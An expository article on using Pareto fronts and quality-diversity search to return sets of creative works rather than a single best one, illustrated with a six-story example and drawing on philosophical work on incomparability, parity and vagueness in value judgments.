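# Pareto fronts and quality-diversity search as alternatives to finding one best creative work

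## Returning a set of works instead of one winner

Multi-objective optimisation, novelty search and quality-diversity search are families of computer search methods that return a collection of candidates instead of a single best one. A search method here means any procedure that produces candidates, measures them, and uses the measurements to decide what to produce next. Most of these methods come from engineering and robotics, but the candidates can also be stories, poems, pictures or product designs. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists image composition and content generation among the applications.

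Most optimisation gives each candidate one number, a scalar score, and returns the candidate with the highest. This is enough when the score captures what people want, but it is less clear that one score can do so for creative work. A story can be original and confused, or coherent and stale, and somebody has to decide what single score each deserves. Language models also tend to answer the same request with close variants of a few stories, so even a long list of high scorers may offer little choice.

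### Six stories and three ways to choose

Suppose a judge gives each of six short stories a mark out of ten for originality and another for coherence, and notes its genre. The judge could be a formula, a trained model, a prompted language model or a person. The last two columns of the table show a weighted sum of the marks, with weights of 0.6 for originality and 0.4 for coherence, and a plain sum.

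| Story | Genre | Originality | Coherence | Weighted score | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | horror | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 11 |
| B | romance | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 11 |
| C | comedy | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| D | western | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 8 |
| E | horror | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 9 |
| F | romance | 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 9 |

Originality and coherence are objectives, meaning axes on which more is better. Genre is a descriptor, which identifies the kind of story without ranking one kind above another. A descriptor can also be a number, such as length or the share of dialogue. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, uses the descriptor for how a candidate solves a problem and the quality score for how well it does so. Descriptors apply to the finished work, not its raw material. Two horror stories may not have a sentence in common, so a search can keep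 changing the wording without ever leaving the genre.

The usual way to choose is to combine the two objectives into one score, which is called scalarisation. Story A gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, the highest weighted score, so the search returns A alone. The score gives a total order, meaning that any two stories can be ranked, ties aside. The runner-up, E, is a slightly odd choice because it is worse than A on both marks and in the same genre. Someone who asked for the top three would get A, E and C, with two horror stories and no romance. Taking the top few stories by weighted score does give a set, but not the kind that Pareto and quality-diversity methods are designed to find.

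The result also depends heavily on the weights. If we swap them, B wins with 6.2. A wins whenever originality has the larger weight, and B wins whenever coherence does. At equal weights, A and B tie on 5.5 and C gets 5. C therefore can't win under any weighted sum of these marks, even though it is the only story that is passable in both originality and coherence.

Pareto dominance compares stories without weighting the objectives. One story dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. By this rule A dominates E, B dominates F, and C dominates D. In the other twelve of the fifteen possible pairs, each story has a better mark on one objective and a worse mark on the other. The stories in these pairs are incomparable under this rule, which means only that their marks differ and neither dominates the other. Philosophers often use "incomparable" more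 narrowly.

An ordering that ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked is a partial order. Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, show that dominance between sets of marks is a strict partial order. No set dominates itself, and if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z. A total order must also rank every pair.

The Pareto front consists of the works that no available work dominates, here A, B and C. When a score ranks all the candidates without ties, the one story that nothing beats also beats every other story. In a partial order, a story can be unbeaten without beating all the others. Nothing beats A, but A beats only E, so there are several unbeaten stories and no overall winner among them. The front also depends on which works are available. If somebody submitted a new comedy with marks of (6, 6), C would drop off the front.

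The person choosing can still apply weights later. Emmerich and Deutz distinguish methods by when that person has to state a preference. Fixing the weights before the search defines a total order, so the computer can look for one winner. Someone who prefers to see the trade-offs first needs a search that works with the partial order and returns the front. In interactive methods, the person states preferences several times during the search.

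Quality-diversity search uses genre, which has played no part so far. It looks for many works of different kinds, each good for its kind. With the plain total as the quality score, A beats E among the horror stories and B beats F among the romances, while C and D are the only works in their genres. The search therefore returns A, B, C and D.

D is now in the set although C is better on both marks, because by design D competes only against other westerns. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) use this point to distinguish their method from ordinary optimisation. Ordinary optimisation, including the kind that returns a Pareto front, does not try to report the best candidate from a region that can produce neither an overall winner nor a member of the front. D is useful to a reader who wants a western, but not to one who doesn't care about genre.

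The two approaches differ less than they appear to, and largely in what they count as an objective. Lin and colleagues rewrite quality-diversity search as a multi-objective problem by spreading many target points (10,000, for instance) across the descriptor space and making each target an objective. A candidate's score on a target is its quality, reduced the farther its descriptor is from the target. A small set does well overall if, for each target, at least one member does well.

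A crude version for the six stories treats each genre as an objective. The marks stay the same, but each story now scores its plain total in its own genre and zero in the rest. C scores zero as a western, so it no longer dominates D, and the front becomes A, B, C and D.

An archive is the collection of works that a search stores and draws on. In a genre-by-genre search, the archive has one slot per genre, and each slot holds the best story found so far in that genre, called its elite. The new (6, 6) comedy would replace C in its slot and leave D in place. D was already off the Pareto front, and the new comedy would not change that.

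### Where the methods come from

Pareto dominance is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, though Emmerich and Deutz note that Francis Edgeworth had mentioned the idea earlier. Its use in evolutionary search is much more recent. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, make altered copies of the better ones and repeat. *Optimising Urban Flood Resilience* (2026) traces the multi-objective branch to David Schaffer's vector-evaluated genetic algorithm of 1984 and David Goldberg's suggestion in 1989 that such algorithms sort candidates by dominance instead of absolute score. Schaffer's algorithm split the population into groups and selected each group on a single objective, and as the slides *Metaheuristics for Multiobjective Optimization* point out, its selection step did not directly use Pareto optimality.

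Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. It selects candidates purely for being unlike earlier ones, with no quality score. To measure novelty, it compares each candidate with an archive of earlier novel ones. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley added local competition, so that a candidate competes on quality with candidates that behave similarly.

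Quality-diversity search grew out of that work. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps the best work found in each. Mouret and Clune gave the first full description in 2015, after earlier work had already used it. Pugh and colleagues introduced the name "quality diversity" in papers of 2015 and 2016. Multimodal optimisation, an older relative, returns several separate peaks of one score. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues distinguish the two because quality-diversity search tries to fill the whole descriptor space, including places where the score has no peak.

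A newer line of work, from the 2020s, changes the generator instead of searching through its outputs. Training rewards a language model for a batch of answers as a whole, so a good answer that differs from the rest of the batch can add more reward than another copy of the favourite. This work has no founding paper as clear-cut as those above.

### Four reasons for wanting a set

People want sets of works for at least four reasons, and results that support one of them often leave the others untouched.

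The simplest reason to return a set is that somebody wants variety. The editor of an anthology may accept every mark in the table, agree that C is the better story, and still print D because the book has no western. The editor is judging the collection as a whole. Sometimes variety also teaches the designer something. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier project that evolved soft-bodied robots, which rarely used a stiff, bone-like material that was available to them. The researchers tried many settings to encourage its use. They could have added a reward for bone, but it was hard to know beforehand how much to ask for, and evolution might have overdone it. They wanted to see the fastest robot at each level of bone use, which a single winner could not show them.

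Keeping a set of works can also help when only one is wanted in the end, because weaker works may lead to better ones later. Lehman and Stanley describe a simulated two-legged walker that falls over on every attempt. A score for walking misses any improvement in how its legs swing, so the search discards attempts it should have built on. They call such attempts stepping stones, and they rewarded novelty as a proxy because nobody can tell in advance which attempts will lead to better ones. In their maze experiments, robots selected for novelty reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than robots selected for getting close to it. On the harder mazes, selecting for closeness almost always failed.

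If the same argument applies to the table, F, the lowest scorer at 3.8, might be two rewrites away from something better than any rewrite of A. But a maze has walls and a known exit, and whether drafts of fiction behave similarly is a separate empirical question. If they do, the set is a means of reaching the good story, and the writer can discard it once that story exists.

Boldi and Spector (2023), in *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?*, distinguish diversity as a goal from diversity as a means. They argue that when there is a single goal, researchers should compare methods only by how well they reach it. Counting the variety of the results would favour methods built to produce variety.

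Boldi and Spector also object that studies tend to compare quality-diversity search with a search on one combined score, which discards information. In a maze, closeness to the goal has a horizontal part and a vertical part. A multi-objective search that scores the two parts separately may keep a robot that gets the horizontal position exactly right and the vertical one badly wrong, and so may produce a varied population without explicitly seeking one. If that is enough to solve the maze, explicitly pursuing diversity added nothing. Boldi and Spector describe how to run the comparison but report no runs, so the question remains open. Their objection is still a fair warning about any experiment in which a method that returns a set beats a search on a single score and the result is credited to diversity.

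A set of works also helps when the works have a proper ranking but the judge is unsure of it, or when users rank the works differently. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe this as common in engineering. People write a cost function, dislike the result, adjust the function and run the search again, and they rarely end up using the optimised design. A large set lets users choose using their own knowledge, including their aesthetic taste.

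When uncertainty is the reason for returning a set, the right set depends on what is uncertain. If readers differ only in how they weight originality against coherence, A and B are enough, because no weighting picks C. But a reader who judges a story by its weaker mark will prefer C. If the judge's marks could be off by a point, D might be better than C, so a cautious editor would keep D too, regardless of genre. In all these cases, more information shrinks the set. An editor who knows that the marks are right and how a particular reader weighs them needs only one story for that reader.

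The remaining reason to return a set is that value may be only partially ordered. There may be no fact about whether story A or story B is better, even for one reader with perfect information. If so, a more accurate judge would not reduce the Pareto front to a single work, and a scalar score would add a ranking that the stories do not have.

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that training agents by trial and error requires only a single reward number rather than several separate scores, partly because one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. One number can represent such a combination, as in the weighted column of the table, but this is possible with any weights, so it doesn't show that one set of weights is correct, or that a correct set exists. A reader's hesitation between A and B doesn't show that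 no correct set exists either, because the reader may only lack information.

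## Testing whether the works can be ranked on one scale

A reader who hesitates between stories A and B may simply think they are equally good. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to rule out equality. It runs as follows:

- A is neither better nor worse than B.
- A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
- A+ is not better than B.
- So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equal to B.

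The conclusion follows because, if A and B were equal, anything better than A would also be better than B. Similarly, someone taller than one of two equally tall people is taller than the other.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002), the philosopher who named the argument, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither is the obvious winner overall. Suppose that neither was more creative, and imagine a Mozart who wrote one more good quartet. He would be slightly more creative than the real Mozart, but it is hard to believe that one quartet would put him ahead of Michelangelo. If it wouldn't, the real Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally creative. Chang adds that every such comparison must specify a respect, so Mozart can be better than Michelangelo at creativity or at chess, but not simply better.

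The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells Derek Parfit's version, which is closer to an editor's job. Two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The First Poet is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. If the First Poet and the Novelist were exactly equal, the jury would have to rank the Second Poet above the Novelist. Parfit thought the jury need not rank them that way.

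Chang also gives an abstract version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. She uses salaries, but rewrites of a story work as well. Suppose a writer improves story X in tiny steps, from a version clearly worse than story Y to one clearly better, and no single step can take X from worse than Y to better than Y. Then some version in between must be neither better nor worse than Y. It can't be equal to Y, because then a version half a step down would be worse than Y and a version half a step up would be better, so a single step would take X from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption.

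### Running the test with a panel

A panel can run the same test on real works. For example, work A might score 9 for originality and 2 for coherence, and work B might score 2 and 9. An editor then repairs a hole in A's plot, producing a version, A+, that scores 3 for coherence. Each judge compares A with B, A+ with A, and A+ with B, and may answer that neither is better. The result is positive if a judge has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A, and still has no preference between A+ and B. A judge who averaged the two marks would instead score A and B at 5.5 and A+ at 6, and so would prefer A+ to B.

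The test should score each judge separately. If half the panel firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B, a small repair to one work may change nobody's mind. The totals then look like evidence that the works can't be ranked on one scale, even though every judge has a complete ranking.

The panel also needs to check that A+ is better than A, because, as Chang allows, an improvement in one respect can make the whole worse. A horror story with a tidier plot, for example, may be less frightening. In a footnote, she also reports Jeff McMahan's worry that someone who drinks coffee and then tea is comparing the tea with a fading memory of the coffee. She responds by switching to an example of two dresses hanging side by side. A panel can compare images and product designs side by side, but not novels.

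The panel should also see some easy pairs, such as B against a very bad horror story. A judge who has no preference even in these pairs is probably not distinguishing between the stories at all, so that judge's other answers mean little.

The search can't replace the panel. A and B both lie on the Pareto front, but Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that two options on a front may be equal, one may be clearly preferable, or they may have no order.

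### Whether the judges just don't know

A positive result rules out equality only if the judges' answers are correct. A and B may have an order that the judges can't detect. Very different works are hard to compare, so a judge who answers that neither is better may only be justified in saying "I can't tell".

Chang replies with a case in which ignorance is hard to believe. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and like neither better, and a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea still doesn't beat the coffee. You are the authority on which drink tastes better to you, so a hidden ranking would have to be one you could never discover. This suggests that the wording of the panel's question matters a great deal, because ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for a panelist's failure to choose when the question is "Which story did you enjoy more?" than when it is "Which is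 the better story?"

For questions of merit, she describes a hiring committee that compares the philosophical talent two candidates have shown in their writing. The members study all the work, argue about it, collect outside opinions and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. She thinks they have positive evidence for that conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a winner. A defender of the hidden ranking can say the committee is wrong, but then has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. Wang describes the ignorance reading as a minority position among philosophers who work on such choices.

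This interpretation gives the strongest reason to pay for better judging. A cheap way to check it is to have a few judges reread the works, discuss them at length, and repeat the test. If preferences appear, more judging is worth the money, and the set can shrink. If the judges still have no preference, there may be a hidden order that no evidence would reveal, but paying more judges wouldn't help find it.

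### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, and a slightly improved legal career still isn't better than the musical one. He concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly. For her, two things are incomparable only if no positive relation of value holds between them. Besides "better", "worse" and "equal", she proposes a fourth such relation, parity. Two works on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal.

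Ruth Chang's chaining argument for parity uses an imagined line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. A small change in one respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on up to Michelangelo. If the small-improvement argument has already ruled out "better", "worse" and "equal" for Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must hold between them, which Chang calls parity.

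The obvious weakness of the chain argument is that many small steps can add up. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, notes that Mozart might be clearly comparable with Talentlessi but clearly not with Michelangelo, with unclear cases in between. The chain would then resemble the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

Chang limits the argument to comparisons that balance one respect against another. It fails under a fixed rule such as dominance. Under that rule, a story with marks of (6, 4) is incomparable with story C, which has (5, 5). One more mark for coherence gives the first story (6, 5), and it then dominates C. This contradicts Chang's principle that a small change in one respect cannot make an incomparable pair comparable.

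The chaining argument is therefore suggestive at best, but someone running a search does not need to settle whether A and B are incomparable or on a par. In either case, better judging will not find a winner, so the search should keep both. The distinction may matter later to anyone who has to justify picking one.

### Vagueness and the grammar of "better"

John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness, without adding a fourth relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good". "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" has borderline cases that no count of hairs would settle. In such a case "A is better than B" would be neither true nor false, whereas Raz would say it is false.

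Broome also tried to show that vagueness rules out incomparability. He relied on a principle that implies, for any stories A and B, that if B is not better than A, and it isn't clearly false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) give a counterexample in *The case for comparability*. Workers are halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it isn't clearly false that the statue is heavier, so by Broome's principle the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. It would follow that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is absurd.

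The vagueness reading can be defended without that principle. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so the reading needs no new relation of value. Chang objects that a borderline case of baldness can be settled by choosing either label, whereas choosing a label for Mozart and Michelangelo seems to leave a real question unanswered. Dorr and colleagues doubt that the two cases feel so different. They imagine a long series of careers, each slightly better than the last, and say that choosing an arbitrary point at which the careers become good is no more comfortable than choosing a label for Mozart and Michelangelo.

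They go further and argue that the ordinary meaning of comparative words requires a complete ranking. People who hear that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's conclude that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false, yet the inference seems valid for any comparative.

Another of their arguments applies directly to the panel test. A good story is surely better than one that isn't good. Suppose the repair turns A, which isn't good, into A+, which is. If B is good, B is better than A. If B isn't good, A+ is better than B. Either way, a premise of the small-improvement argument is false. Defenders of incomparability could say that the pattern disappears at the boundary between good and not good, but the trade-offs there look the same as everywhere else. The same problem would arise at the boundaries for "very good" and "extremely good".

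Dorr and colleagues explain positive results in two ways. People will say that George Carlin wasn't funnier than Richard Pryor, that Pryor wasn't funnier than Carlin, and that they weren't equally funny. In their view, "not" here means "not definitely", as it does when someone calls a man neither bald nor not bald. They also suggest that the standard of comparison shifts during the test. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good without believing that one extra class taught would make one better, because it is comparing them coarsely. A judge may likewise compare A with B coarsely and A+ with A finely. A panel can guard against this shift by asking, for every pair, whether either story is even slightly better.

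The linguistic case is a strong account of how people use "better", but it gives little support to the scalar score, because it implies that A is better than B, worse or equal without giving any way to find out which. If it is vague which story is better, more judging won't settle it, and the search should keep both. An editor may still decide what "better" means for one anthology and rank the stories by that, but the order would then depend partly on the editor's decision.

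### What every permissible ranking has in common

Rabinowicz defines parity more exactly by defining value through preference. X is better than Y if reason requires people who know both to prefer X, so that every permissible ranking puts X above Y. X and Y are equal if reason requires indifference. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer X and also permissible to prefer Y. The model also allows for gaps, where someone neither prefers one item nor is indifferent between them, which lets him separate parity from incomparability.

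We can illustrate the idea with the six stories if we assume that rankings come from weighted sums, which Rabinowicz doesn't require. We also assume that any weight on originality from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, with the rest on coherence. We then need to check only the two extreme weights.

| Story | Marks (originality, coherence) | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
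| B | (2, 9) | 6.2 | 4.8 | |
| A | (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 | on a par |
| A+ | (9, 3) | 5.4 | 6.6 | on a par |
| A, heavily revised | (9, 5) | 6.6 | 7.4 | better |
| D | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 4.0 | worse |

The small repair fits the pattern of the small-improvement argument, because A+ beats A at every permissible weight but still loses to B at 0.4. The heavy revision wins at every permissible weight. A panel can therefore learn more by testing improvements of several sizes than just one, because the size needed to beat B roughly indicates how wide the permissible range is. A and B also rank above D at every permissible weight, although neither dominates it, so a panel that keeps a set of works can still drop D.

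The model has a technical flaw. Suppose that some permissible rankings put X above Y and the rest rank them equally. Then X is at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X, but X isn't better, because nobody is required to prefer it. Dorr and colleagues find this unacceptable, while Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he concedes that the original model is open to several objections and reinterprets preference to avoid them.

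Deciding which rankings are permissible is the harder problem for a search. A panel's preferences are evidence, but some judges may be careless or biased. Judges can also disagree without any of them being mistaken. Riggle, in *Convergence, Community, and Force in Aesthetic Discourse*, argues that people who discuss art need not aim at agreement. If so, pushing the judges towards a consensus could remove differences that the search should keep.

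### Rankings within and across genres

Even if A and B can't be ranked against each other, many other works can. In *Non-Monotonic Theories of Aesthetic Value*, Kubala defends a "Gradability Constraint", which holds that aesthetic value allows for better and worse. For example, masterpieces are better than amateurish attempts in the same medium. The constraint doesn't require every pair of works to be ranked, and Kubala accepts that Beethoven's last piano sonata and Schubert's may not be comparable. It also doesn't guarantee a numerical scale. Kubala writes that if many pairs can't be ranked, it may not make sense to model aesthetic value in degrees, as a scalar score does.

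Ronald Dworkin, whom Kubala quotes, thought comparisons across genres and traditions are accurate only to an order of magnitude. He ranked Shakespeare above Jasper Johns and Picasso above Vivaldi, but saw no precise ranking among the geniuses at the top of different genres. Riggle (2024), in *Aesthetic Ranking*, goes further for very distant practices and thinks it makes no sense to ask whether an album by A Tribe Called Quest is better than Picasso's *Guernica*. Riggle still thinks a list of authors that ranks John Ogilby above Milton would be wrong.

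The popularity of published rankings is weak evidence that a complete order of artworks exists. Riggle finds that well-known rankings often fail basic standards of accuracy. *Rolling Stone*'s list of the 200 greatest singers leaves out Celine Dion without a clear reason. The music site Pitchfork averages several contributors' ratings to score albums from 0.0 to 10.0, in steps of a tenth, but doesn't normally revise its scores. Riggle argues that such rankings exist mainly to get people listening and arguing, which they can do without being accurate.

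If Dworkin is right, a panel should find more positive results between works from different genres than between works from the same genre, so it should test the two kinds of pair separately. A repair that makes one horror story better than another may not settle whether it is better than a romance. In that case, a single score may be good enough within each genre, and the search needs to return a set of works only across genres.

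## Pareto dominance as a model of partly ordered creative value

If the value of creative works is only partly ordered, a search needs a rule that ranks some pairs of works and leaves the others unranked. Pareto dominance is the simplest such rule. It ranks one work above another only if the first is at least as good on every axis, such as originality and coherence, and better on at least one, so nobody has to decide how much originality makes up for a loss of coherence.

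Dominance also depends only on the order of the marks on each axis. If a judge squares every mark for originality, the weighted sums change but the Pareto front stays the same. This suits creative work, because it is much easier to defend calling one work more original than another than calling it twice as original.

Even so, the verdict that story A is better than story E depends on which axes were chosen. If E is far better written and nobody scored the prose, the verdict may be wrong. Adding an axis for prose could correct this, but every added axis makes dominance rarer.

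### Whether suitable axes always exist

A panel could produce a partial order without marks by comparing the works in pairs and saying which is better, or that neither is. It isn't obvious that dominance could reproduce these verdicts.

Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, proved that every partial order is the intersection of some collection of complete rankings. So if verdicts about creative works form a partial order, there is a set of complete rankings in which X is above Y in all of them exactly when the verdicts place X above Y.

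The proof starts with two works that the panel left unranked. By an earlier result of Edward Szpilrajn, there is a complete ranking that respects all the panel's verdicts and puts the first work above the second, and another that respects them and puts the second above the first. Collecting two such rankings for every unranked pair gives a set in which every ranking respects the panel's verdicts, but each unranked pair appears in both orders. If a work's place in each ranking is used as its score on a separate axis, one work dominates another exactly when the panel ranked it higher. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) calls the rankings in this application "scales" of preference.

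The dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of rankings needed to reproduce it. The order on the six stories has dimension two, since the originality ranking (A, E, C, D, B, F) and the coherence ranking (B, F, C, D, A, E) are enough.

Some orders need many more rankings. Suppose there are three stories, X1, X2 and X3, and three others, Y1, Y2 and Y3. Each Y beats every X except the one with its own number, with which it is incomparable. Because X1 and Y1 are incomparable, at least one ranking must put X1 above Y1. Likewise, at least one must put X2 above Y2. A single ranking cannot do both. Since Y2 beats X1 and Y1 beats X2, it would have to run Y2, X1, Y1, X2, Y2, which puts Y2 above itself. The same argument applies to any two of the pairs, so each of the three needs its own ranking. With 500 stories of each sort, the same pattern needs 500 rankings.

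The pattern above is the worst case. Hiraguti (1955), in *On the Dimension of Orders*, proved that the dimension of an order on four or more works is at most half the number of works, rounded down. According to *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013), Bogart and Trotter later showed that for eight or more works, this pattern is the only kind of order whose dimension is exactly half the number of works.

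Another of Hiraguti's bounds is more useful to an editor. If the works fall into k groups, each completely ranked, then k rankings are enough to represent the whole order. So if a single score works within each genre, an anthology with four genres needs at most four rankings to represent every comparison, including those across genres. The horror ranking keeps all the known comparisons and otherwise puts each horror story above every story with which it is incomparable. The romance ranking does the same for romances, so an incomparable horror story and romance appear in opposite orders in the two rankings.

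The axes still need not be natural or measurable. An editor might reject the verdict that C beats D, because C is a comedy and D is a western, but accept all the other dominance verdicts on the six stories. Two rankings can represent this editor's views too. The first is still the originality ranking (A, E, C, D, B, F). The second is the coherence ranking with C and D swapped (B, F, D, C, A, E), and it is hard to name any quality that it measures.

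The construction also derives its axes from a finished set of verdicts and gives no way to place a seventh story on them. This makes it unsuitable for a search, which has to score stories that nobody has compared with anything yet. The theorem therefore answers the objection that some partial orders are too complicated for dominance, but it doesn't show that anyone can know the right axes in advance.

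### How the front grows with the number of axes

Suppose that works get random marks on each of d axes, with no ties and no relation between one axis and another. The chance that a given work beats another on every axis is (1/2)^d. Either work could be the winner, so the expected share of pairs in which one work dominates the other is twice that, and it halves with each added axis.

| Axes | Share of pairs in which one work dominates | Expected number of undominated works out of 1,000 |
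|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 765 |

To calculate the last column, we list the works from best to worst on the first axis. A work can only be dominated by one above it in the list, so the kth work is on the front if none of the k − 1 works above it beats it on all the remaining axes. With two axes, this means that it has the best second mark of the first k works, and the probability of this is 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5.

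For more axes, let M(n, d) be the expected number of undominated works among n works on d axes. The work in place k is undominated on the other d − 1 axes with probability M(k, d − 1)/k, so

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

The figures in the table come from starting with M(n, 1) = 1 and applying the formula repeatedly. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel began studying these counts in 1966. *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* gives the same sum for two axes and its extension to more axes.

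Real marks are not independent. If good writers tend to do well on everything, the front is smaller than in the table. If more original works are usually less coherent, it is larger, and in the extreme case where every gain on one axis brings a loss on the other, all 1,000 works are on the front. The table is therefore a useful baseline, but not a forecast for any particular search. A front of 150 works on five axes may be that large only because there are five axes, so its size is not evidence that the works are excellent in 150 different ways.

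Adding an axis, even a worthless one, can break an exact tie, but it can't make incomparable stories comparable. If we also score the stories on their number of semicolons, some bad stories will join the front.

### Tiny gains and huge losses

Under Pareto dominance, a very small advantage on one axis can keep a very bad work from being dominated. A story with marks of (9, 9) is excellent, but it doesn't dominate one with (9.1, 0).

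Chang points out that a "nominal" example of one kind of merit can almost always be compared with a "notable" example of another. Her bad sculptor Talentlessi, for example, is clearly less creative than Mozart. But suppose Mozart scores 10 for music and 0 for sculpture, and Talentlessi scores 0 for music and 1 for sculpture. Neither dominates the other, so Pareto dominance treats this pair the same way as Mozart and Michelangelo, which is surely a mistake.

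Chang describes economists who thought that one person's well-being cannot be weighed against another's. On that assumption, it makes sense to use the Pareto rule, which calls one state of affairs better only if someone gains and nobody loses. The assumption is much less plausible for a story, because one reader judges both its originality and its coherence, and can often tell that a large gain in one is worth a small loss in the other, even without an exact exchange rate.

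The mildest repair is to ignore small losses. Let x and y be the marks of works X and Y on an axis. X beats Y if x ≥ y − ε on every axis and x ≥ y + δ on at least one, where ε is the largest loss to ignore and δ is the smallest gain that counts. With ε = 1 and δ = 2, Mozart beats Talentlessi. Tolerances also help when the judge's marks are noisy, since a random half-point lead no longer keeps a weak work on the front.

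But tolerances can make the ordering circular. With the same settings and three axes, suppose three works have marks of (5, 5, 5), (3, 6, 6) and (4, 4, 7). The first beats the second because it is two points higher on one axis and only one point lower on each of the others. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Every work loses to another, so the front is empty.

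Cycles like this are impossible if δ > (k − 1)ε, where k is the number of axes, because then every winner has a higher total than the loser. Even then, X can beat Y and Y can beat Z without X beating Z, since the ignored losses add up. Rounding the marks to coarse steps and applying ordinary dominance does give a partial order, but two almost identical marks may fall on different sides of a step.

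A tolerance has another limit, which is that it takes no account of the size of the gain. A loss of 1.1 points blocks the comparison even if the other axis shows a gain of 10. Bounds on acceptable trade-offs deal with this. Let o be X's mark for originality minus Y's, and let c be the same difference for coherence. Choose a number t greater than 1. Then X beats Y if

o + t × c ≥ 0 and t × o + c ≥ 0,

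and o and c are not both zero. In words, a gain on one axis makes up for a loss on the other if it is at least t times as large. When plotted, the pairs (o, c) that count as wins form a wedge, which mathematicians call a cone. Ordinary dominance accepts only the quarter of the plane where neither difference is negative. A finite t widens that quarter.

The rule approaches ordinary dominance as t grows, and a ranking by total marks as t falls towards 1. In between, it remains a partial order, because if A beats B and B beats C, adding the two differences in marks gives a win for A over C. Mozart beats Talentlessi for any t up to 10. If the marks on the two axes are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, ordinary dominance ranks half of all pairs, and the rule with t = 3 ranks about 70% of them.

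With more than two axes, X beats Y if X's weighted total is at least as high as Y's for every set of weights in an agreed range, and higher for at least one. The rule therefore keeps the comparisons that all the permitted rankings share. For two axes, t = 3 allows weights on originality from 1/4 to 3/4.

A search that uses such a cone can still keep compromise works. For the six stories, setting t = 1.5 allows weights on originality from 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as in the earlier example of permissible rankings. A and B beat D, as they did there, but C stays on the front. A has 4 more points of originality than C and 3 fewer of coherence, and it would need a lead of 4.5 in originality to beat C. At every weight in the range some story has a higher total than C, but no single story does so across the whole range.

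Both repairs give up the advantage of using only the order of the marks. A tolerance makes sense only if a point means roughly the same thing at the bottom of an axis as at the top, and a cone also requires points on different axes to be comparable. If the judge can't supply marks like that, the editor is probably better off with ordinary dominance and a long front, perhaps with a minimum mark on each axis to remove the worst cases.

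### Qualities that can go too far

The model so far assumes that more is better on every axis. Kubala notes that one artwork may be prettier than another in a way that makes it a worse work, and a critic may then call it "too pretty". If prettiness is an axis, dominance always ranks the prettier of two otherwise equal paintings higher, even when its prettiness makes it worse. A search will then keep moving toward prettier paintings for as long as it runs. The order now contains false comparisons, which are worse than missing ones.

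The usual repair is a target range. If the best works have a mark between l and u, replace each mark x by

s(x) = −max(l − x, 0, x − u).

A mark inside the range scores 0, and a mark outside it loses one point for each point of distance from the range. With a range of 4 to 7 for prettiness, a painting at 9 scores −2 and a painting at 3 scores −1. The editor can then treat s as an ordinary objective when checking for dominance. The many ties at 0 help keep the front short, because differences inside the range no longer prevent one painting from dominating another. The formula penalizes a painting that is two points too pretty as much as one that is two points too plain, but the editor can change this by multiplying the penalty on one side by a constant.

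A fixed range is not enough when the right amount of a quality depends on the rest of the work. Frank Sibley argued that qualities such as wit and elegance are merits in general, but can be faults in a particular work because of how they interact with its other qualities. For example, jokes can ruin a tragedy even if they would improve a comedy. Monroe Beardsley, by contrast, thought a few basic criteria, such as unity and intensity, always count in a work's favour.

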